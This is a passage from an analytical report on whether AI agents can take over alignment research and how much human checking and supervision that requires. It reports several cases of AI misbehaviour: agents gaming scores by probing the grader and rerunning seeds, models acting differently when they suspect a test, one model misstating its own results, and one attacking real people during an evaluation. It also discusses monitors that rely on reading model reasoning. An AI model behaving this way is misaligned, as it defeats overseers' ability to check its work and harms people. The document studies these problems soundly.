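The harm from not training juniors takes longer to appear. One company in Anthropic's study decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Suppose it takes five years to train an analyst who can work alone, and a company stops hiring juniors in 2026 and resumes in 2029. It will notice nothing until 2031, because the juniors it hired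 earlier will still be becoming experts. Then no new analysts will be ready for three years, and the managers who saved the money may have moved on. A company can fill the gap by poaching experts from competitors, but that leaves the field as a whole just as short of them.

Companies may be able to train juniors differently. Huxiu describes law firms where AI now writes some first drafts, and junior lawyers develop their judgement by reviewing them with senior lawyers. This could teach a junior more than drafting alone did, since the senior lawyer explains each correction. It also takes more of the senior lawyer's time, which a forecast of savings should include.

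Even experts who stay may lose some of their skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, but still did some of the examinations without it. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

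The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so lack of training does not explain the drop. But the study was observational and included only 19 doctors, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 of the examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. With AI they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up only part of the loss.

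Three months is too short to show whether the skill would have kept declining or how quickly it would return with practice. If the effect is real, a company cannot assume that the experts it keeps can take the work back whenever the software fails. It would have to give them regular work without AI and test how well they do it, which would reduce the savings from cutting staff.

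## How much alignment research AI systems can do

In 2026 several groups measured how well AI systems do research, and two of the studies, both from Anthropic, were about alignment. AI agents did better than experienced people on problems where software can score every attempt. They did much worse on research that a person has to read and judge, and hardly anyone has tested them on alignment research of that kind.

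### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published a study of a small version of this problem, in which a weak AI model takes the human's role and labels training examples for a stronger model to learn from. In the main task, the weak model judges which of two chatbot answers is better.

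The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

**PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)**

"Teacher" is the weak model's accuracy. "Student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

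Two researchers spent seven days on this problem, tuned four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents came up with their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. With the accuracies in the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, which worked about seven times as many hours as the two researchers and had the researchers' code to start from. Still, the researchers probably would not have closed so wide a gap by tuning the same four methods for a few more weeks.

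Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The experiments used very small models, so the researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly. A single attempt is weak evidence either way, but the study did not demonstrate a benefit to any model that people use.

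### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs instead. They also worked out which AI model had written each program and which models made more mistakes.

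Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring system by submitting their predictions, changing one and submitting again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. With any looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. Testing the methods on harder problems of the same kind did not expose the tricks either, because the most common answer is often correct on those problems too.

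Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had the agents compete on the chat task, which was the hardest to game, and used mathematics and coding only to test finished methods. The 0.94 on mathematics is therefore better evidence than the 0.97, which the agents reached with no limit on how often they could check their score.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

The second study, from August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of making a model safer. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways:

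| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something it knows to be false |
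| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

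The program ran three to five public tests and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each. It combined these results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores 40%, and one that closes none of the gap on the second test scores zero, however well it does on the first.

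The agents found a method that worked for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they also did better in Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent situations that might provoke another into misbehaving.

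### The comparison with human methods

For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and the best agent method beat the best human one in all seven cases. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of six researchers' methods, while the 85% averages the best results from several runs of more than a hundred attempts. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best researcher probably closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap.

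The researchers also had only one attempt and never saw a score, so they could not fix a method that improved two tests and slightly worsened a third. For three of the seven failures, no human method both preserved the model's other abilities and scored above zero, though some of those methods might have needed only a small correction. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that the best of about 150 noisy scores will be too high.

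Even so, the agents' methods are useful. On the four failures where a human method scored above zero and passed the ability check, the agents beat the best human method after 8.6 hours on average. A safety team with a good test for a known failure can now get a decent first solution in about a day. The study does not measure how well the same researchers would have done with the agents' help.

### What the August study left untested

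Chen and colleagues note that the tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that they cover only failures people already know about and can measure. They add that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company might well do before releasing a model.

The methods may also have reduced the models' abilities more than Anthropic's summary suggests. Agents had to preserve performance in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. Other abilities, which the study did not measure, may also have declined.

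Cheating was rarer than in April. A monitor confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method that the study reports as its best. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents copied the format of a test into their training data, and some disguised a forbidden plan.

The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tended to write down what they were doing. That tendency may not last. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's tests show it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning.

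Another experiment came closer to handing alignment research over to an AI system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, and a released model also has to behave well in situations that no audit covers.

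### Choosing and interpreting experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight AI research tasks included making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

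Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 17 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40. With so few tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for the experts. On most tasks it faced the best of only two or three people, and the experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

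In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best human experts first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the results varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. A safety team that skips this step may adopt a method that did well only by chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were missing from the literature. The human experts did not introduce any either. The tasks may not have required new ideas, and the experts had at most 40 hours of chip time to try unusual approaches.

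### Research without a score

In the part of *TasteVal* most relevant to alignment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress, as researchers usually do. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result, and the experts, who never tried the harder version, might have done worse on it too.

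Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked agents for whole papers. They gave each of two agents the central question of an unpublished conference submission, and the people who had written the submission then reviewed the agent's paper. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, according to Research & Development World. Reviewers complained of weak experiments and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own, but unsupported conclusions are a fault in any approach.

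In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this does not mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements and a person still has to find and fix the rest.

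GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An alignment researcher who made the same mistake could report that a model never reveals a dangerous plan, even though the test had cut the model off before it could answer.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them review each other's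 research.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and a company might accept lower-quality work for a first draft. The models are also improving. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes, from early evidence, that AI systems cannot yet do so. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark covering 11 fields, including alignment, on which the best model scores 12%. The score combines all 11 fields, some as distant as law and chip design, so it is weak evidence about alignment.

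### What a workday of agent effort measures

OpenAI calculated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by adding up how long all the agents in its research organisation ran and dividing by eight hours. This means that agents run for about 25 hours for each eight-hour day that a person works. A researcher who left a single agent running around the clock would produce almost the same figure, so it doesn't show that agents are already doing three quarters of OpenAI's research.

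Agents' running time measures how much people use them, but not how much human work they replace or whether they discover anything. Total running time can also grow very quickly without anyone working differently, because one person can start many agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI were regularly running more than 60 agent-hours a day.

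The figure covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for safety research. Very little of what the agents write is planning. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article that accompanies the study by Kirgis and colleagues, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a safety team spends half its hours on tasks that agents can do 100 times as fast. The team gets just under twice as fast, because the other half of its work takes as long as before. If the company then dismisses half the team, output falls back to roughly what it was without agents. If agents could speed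 up 90% of the hours by the same factor, the full team would be about nine times as fast, and half the team could still produce about four and a half times the original output. No AI company seems to have published what share of its safety staff's hours agents can speed up.

On the day OpenAI published the figure, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He also wants OpenAI to build an automated researcher and use it on alignment, but he thinks progress in alignment may not keep up with progress in capabilities, even with agents' help.

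### Which alignment tasks the evidence covers

Alignment tasks differ in whether software can score the result, and the good results all come from tasks where it can.

| Task | Automatic score? | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known kind of misbehaviour | Yes | Agents succeeded on all ten failures (Chen and colleagues) |
| Training a strong model from weak labels | Yes | Agents far ahead of two researchers on small models; no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 (Wen and colleagues) |
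| Making a model resist adversarial prompts | Yes | Part of a set of tasks on which the best model beat experts overall (Jaffe and Sherburn) |
| Deciding whether a surprising result is real | Rarely | Models weaker than experts (Jaffe and Sherburn); a faulty setup mistaken for a finding (Hong and colleagues) |
| Designing a test for a new kind of misbehaviour | No | Not tested; people chose the tests in both Anthropic studies |
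| Choosing which problem to work on | No | Not tested in *TasteVal*; a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Judging whether a model is scheming or safe to release | No | Not tested |

An automatic score makes a task easier to hand over, but somebody still has to check that the score measures the right thing. In April the agents gamed a score even though it was precise. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to overlook an AI system's mistakes on tasks that have no such score, so a company has the least evidence about the work in which errors would be hardest to find.

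These studies cover only research, which is one of the four jobs that safety staff do. None of them measured how well agents investigate a report of misuse or decide whether to delay a release. A company could reasonably use the August results to reassign people who mainly tune models against standard tests, but not to justify a smaller team of investigators.

Tasks that have no automatic score can gain one. Deception can be scored automatically today because people built tests for it, and each new test turns another vague problem into one that agents can work on. Anthropic also hopes that better ways of learning from weak teachers could eventually train agents to judge work with no clear answer, such as planning a research project. But Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so the unscored tasks may well lag for some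 time.

These results will also go out of date quickly. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and today's models would probably do better on the same problem. In *TasteVal*, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A company that plans its staffing around the first trend will expect to need far fewer researchers by next year than one that uses the second. Both trends come from tasks that are scored automatically.

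## The human work that automated research creates

When AI agents run a team's experiments, people still have to choose the questions, check the methods, repeat surprising results, read anything that might change a decision and take responsibility for the conclusion. Most of this work falls under C in the formula for net hours freed. No AI company appears to have published how much time its safety staff spend on it, so the best measurements come from studies of scientists and programmers.

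Some of these jobs grow faster than others. A team can choose one question and let agents run 300 experiments on it, so choosing questions takes little more time as output grows. Checking takes more time as results increase, unless the team leaves some unread. Responsibility for the conclusion is hard to divide, because whoever signs a company's risk report has to understand the evidence well enough to defend it, even if agents produced all of it.

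### More ideas than scientists can test

In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group published a study of how scientists use AI, based partly on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study. But 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

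Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI had produced, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. More than half of these scientists kept at least three quarters of the time they saved, which is a good result. But these are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented because the survey used online panels. Most of the scientists were probably also checking answers to questions they had put to the AI themselves. It may well take longer to check the work of agents that ran overnight on experiments nobody in the team designed.

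The backlog is harder to interpret, because leaving a bad hypothesis untested does no harm. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the ideas, though he suspects many are worth considering. Somebody then has to choose among them. He thinks AI could help by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but people would still have to decide how much each criterion should count. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A safety team with the same tendency would do a lot of research on failures it already understands.

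Most alignment experiments run on computers, so alignment researchers, unlike biologists, do not have to wait for a laboratory, though they may have to wait for chips. Their work is more likely to be delayed when someone has to decide what a result means. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

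### Code review

Software companies record every change to their code, so researchers can see where work accumulates. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed about 300 million of these records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

Chen and Stratton found that after a firm adopted AI agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished tasks rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

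Review held up the extra code. Most firms have a second programmer read each change before it goes into the product. These reviews now took longer, involved more comments and more often sent the code back for revision. If each review took 10% longer (an invented figure), 23% more reviews would mean 35% more work for the reviewers. At Meta, the number of internal code changes had also grown much faster than the number of changes that reached users.

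Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on jobs. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so they could have missed a typical firm cutting one engineer in ten. The results also depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. The data end in March 2026, before the release of the strongest current models, which may write code that needs less revision.

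### METR's trials

Programmers can also be wrong about how much time they save. In early 2025 METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task in their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The tools they used are now long out of date. The misjudgement is more likely than the slowdown to recur, since doctors with AI scribes made a similar one.

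METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI and new developers in 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. Some people then wrongly claimed that METR had shown an 18% gain.

METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people who benefited most were dropping out. Some developers refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour added to the problem. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task took when they had worked on something else while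 the agent ran.

A company that wants to measure what AI saves before it cuts safety staff can do so only by comparing work done with AI to work done without it. The longer the safety team has used the tools, the fewer people will agree to do without them, so a company that plans to decide on staffing in 2028 might have to collect its baseline now.

METR has since tried a way around this by giving people different AI models instead of taking AI away. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. These figures exclude the time agents spend running by themselves, which makes them the right measure for a staffing decision. But the pilot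 compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. A script's speed is also easy to check, so the result may not apply to research that is harder to evaluate.

The best evidence that human review will not stop research from speeding up also comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

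The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Still, if checking had overwhelmed people at Anthropic, its models would probably not be improving so fast.

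Much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where software can do a lot of the checking. A real acceleration could therefore still leave safety staff worse off, because they would have more capable models to assess each year and many of their own questions have no clear answer.

### Why mathematics is the favourable case

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

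OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Only 0.4% of the manuscripts were withdrawn, but that reflects only problems found within a day. A reader who checked either of the dependent papers line by line but trusted the construction would have approved the paper.

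About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. That leaves roughly 400 for people to read. A specialist who needed a week for each would take about nine years to read them all.

The other 325 or so need far less reading. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A mathematician still has to read the definitions and the final statement to make sure they express the original problem, but can leave the argument to the program. For a 100-page proof, that might mean reading two pages. If a sign error breaks the argument, some step will not follow, and the checker will reject the proof. The same check applies whoever wrote the proof, so even a system trying to deceive its readers could not get a false step accepted.

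Most alignment claims have no such checker. If an agent reports that a new training method makes a model honest, a program can rerun the training and confirm that the model's score on an honesty test rose by 30 points, but not that the model will be honest with users next year. Nobody knows how to write "honest" as a formal statement that covers every conversation the model might have, so a person has to judge whether the test is a good enough substitute. A test score is also much weaker protection than a proof checker, since Anthropic's agents found several ways to raise a score without solving the problem.

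Outsiders can also help less with alignment than with mathematics. Researchers objected to OpenAI keeping its mathematics model closed, but they could check the proofs without it. To check a claim about how an unreleased model behaves, they would need access to the model. Unless a company grants that access, its own staff have to do all the checking.

### Models that suspect a test

Checking models is getting harder for the people who test them. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can catch an AI system when it does something undesirable. The paper gives evidence that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

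Models often recognise a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI point out in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, an evaluator cannot tell whether it would have behaved well without that suspicion.

Tests can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models may have been guessing what the testers wanted and often getting it wrong.

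A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher took a task in which the model could cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% with the older Fable 5.1. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which is the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's study. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

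Evaluators therefore also have to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, make the test more realistic, and compare the model's behavior in the test with its behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two.

Incidents create more work. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had to build simulated copies of the test to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real, so evaluators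 cannot close these cases quickly.

The institute also paused its riskiest cyber tests. Several of its teams, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened the agents' internet access, set up live monitoring of test runs and reconsidered how they design the tests. By 1 October they could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A staffing plan based on the hours it takes to run a test would not have included these tasks.

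### A team of twenty

Checking and supervising AI's work reduces the staff time that automation saves. Suppose a team of 20 researchers works 800 hours a week, and AI takes over 480 of those hours. If people then spend 240 hours a week checking the results and 80 supervising the agents, the net saving is 480 − 240 − 80 = 160 hours, the work of four people. A manager who counted only the 480 hours might plan to cut 12 posts.

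If the manager cuts 12 posts anyway, the remaining eight people can supply 320 hours. The old work that AI cannot do takes all of that time, leaving none for checking or supervision. The manager may think the cut has succeeded, because nothing visibly breaks on the day the checking stops.

Agents are also likely to produce more than the people they replaced. If the team's output triples and checking grows with it, checking takes 720 hours, and 480 − 720 − 80 = −320, so the team would need eight more people even if nobody had left.

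The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. In the example, checking uses half the hours AI takes over, but most of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey spent a quarter of their saved time on it or less. If checking used a quarter of the hours, it would take 120 hours and the team could spare seven people. With triple the output, checking would take 360 hours and the team could spare one person.

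The team could also read only some of the reports. If agents try 300 training methods, people can check the 100 most promising, and the team can still spare four people. This works well when the team needs only one effective method, but badly when agents are looking for faults in a model that the company is about to release, because any of the 200 unread reports could describe a serious fault.

### When AI can do the checking

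Supporters of a smaller team will reply that AI can also do most of the checking. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical. An AI checker can read every result without getting bored.

Suppose the team of 20 produces 300 results a week, and each takes a person 2.4 hours to check, which gives the 720 hours. An AI checker reads all 300 results and flags 30 as suspicious. People check those 30 (72 hours) and a random tenth of the other 270 (65 hours), and spend 40 hours a week maintaining the checker. Checking and maintenance together take 177 hours of human work instead of 720, and the team can spare between five and six people even with triple the output.

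Flagged results are probably the difficult ones, though. If each takes three times as long as an ordinary result, the total rises to 321 hours and the team can spare only two people.

| Hours per week | Same output | Triple output | Triple output, AI checks first | As before, but flagged results take three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old work AI takes over | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Checking by people | 240 | 720 | 177 | 321 |
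| Supervision | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Net hours freed | 160 | −320 | 223 | 79 |
| Staff | 4 to spare | 8 short | 5 to 6 to spare | 2 to spare |

Skimming the flagged results would save those hours, but it can lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag. The researcher who tested Fable 5.2 was short of time and skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work was convincing, so the researcher thought the grader had a bug and nearly overruled it. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model's account misstated the numbers in its own code.

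An AI checker also has to be capable enough to check the agent it is assigned to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in which agents were given a second task to pursue alongside their main one, and another model tried to spot it. Success depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that has its best model do the research may have no stronger model to check it with. It could use another copy of the same model, but the copy may have the same blind spots, and in Epoch AI's tests models preferred their own output to better work by people.

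The team then has to find out how many errors the checker misses. Suppose 15 of each week's 300 results are seriously wrong and the checker flags 12 of them. The other three are among the 270 it passed. People who read a random tenth of those will find one about every three weeks, if they recognise it. After three months they will have found about four, which is too few to tell a checker that misses 20% of errors from one that misses 40%.

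A quicker method, similar to one Bowkis and colleagues suggest, is to plant errors. If staff hide 20 flawed results among the real ones each week and the checker catches 16 of them, then after four weeks they can estimate its success rate at 80%, plus or minus about nine percentage points. But someone has to write convincing flawed research every week, which takes time and a good knowledge of how such research goes wrong. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error the staff could think of.

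## How far the health-record case applies to alignment research

The history of electronic health records helps explain how a company can miscount what AI saves, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much AI will save.

| Point | Health records | Alignment research | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose budget shows the saving | Typists' wages fell; doctors did more typing | Reviewers' salaries would fall; senior researchers would do more checking | Similar risk |
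| Source of the evidence | Hospitals where the software had worked | Mostly problems that software can score | Similar risk |
| Explanation of failures | Poor implementation | Poor instructions, or an old model | Similar risk |
| Who pays for the evidence | EHR vendors, among others | Often the company that sells the AI | Greater risk |
| Work left out of the estimate | Entering records | Checking and supervising agents | Similar risk |
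| Speed of improvement | Years | Months | Favours automation |
| What the software does | Stores and moves records | Designs, runs and interprets experiments | Favours automation |
| Outside paperwork | Billing rules affect every visit | Reports on models and incidents | Favours automation for now |
| How people notice a problem | Doctors work late | Perhaps nobody notices | Favours keeping people |
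| Response to being measured | None | May learn to pass the test | Favours keeping people |
| Cost of a late correction | Extra work, some harm to patients | Retraining, or harm from a released model | Favours keeping people |

### Miscounting the savings

RAND counted typists' wages as a saving and left out the time doctors would spend typing. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted the salaries of dismissed reviewers as a saving but left out the hours of the researchers who took over their cases. It could correct the mistake more easily than the American health system, because it employs both groups and can add up their hours. But if it saved $3 million on safety staff and then released a dangerous model, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

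The evidence on automated alignment research is less biased than RAND's evidence on health records, because Anthropic's researchers also reported that their agents cheated and that one method brought no clear gain on a larger model. A manager would go wrong mainly by applying these results to a whole safety department.

Wen and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that they applied that method badly, much as RAND blamed failures on poor implementation. Accepting such an explanation does little harm if a company waits for a successful trial before it cuts staff, but RAND's projection assumed success in advance.

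AI research already has a problem with uncounted work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The percentage does not show how long the supervision takes or whether the supervisor understands what Claude did.

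People can make most of the final decisions and still be able to check less of the work. During the development of an AI system described in *Atria Dawn* (2026), people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters, and in 93.4% of those about goals or scope. Over four weeks, the agents went from taking 11.0 actions for each human prompt to taking 28.5, measured by the daily median. Someone with time to inspect five actions per prompt would have inspected 45% of them at the start of that period and 18% at the end.

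### Why AI may do better than health records

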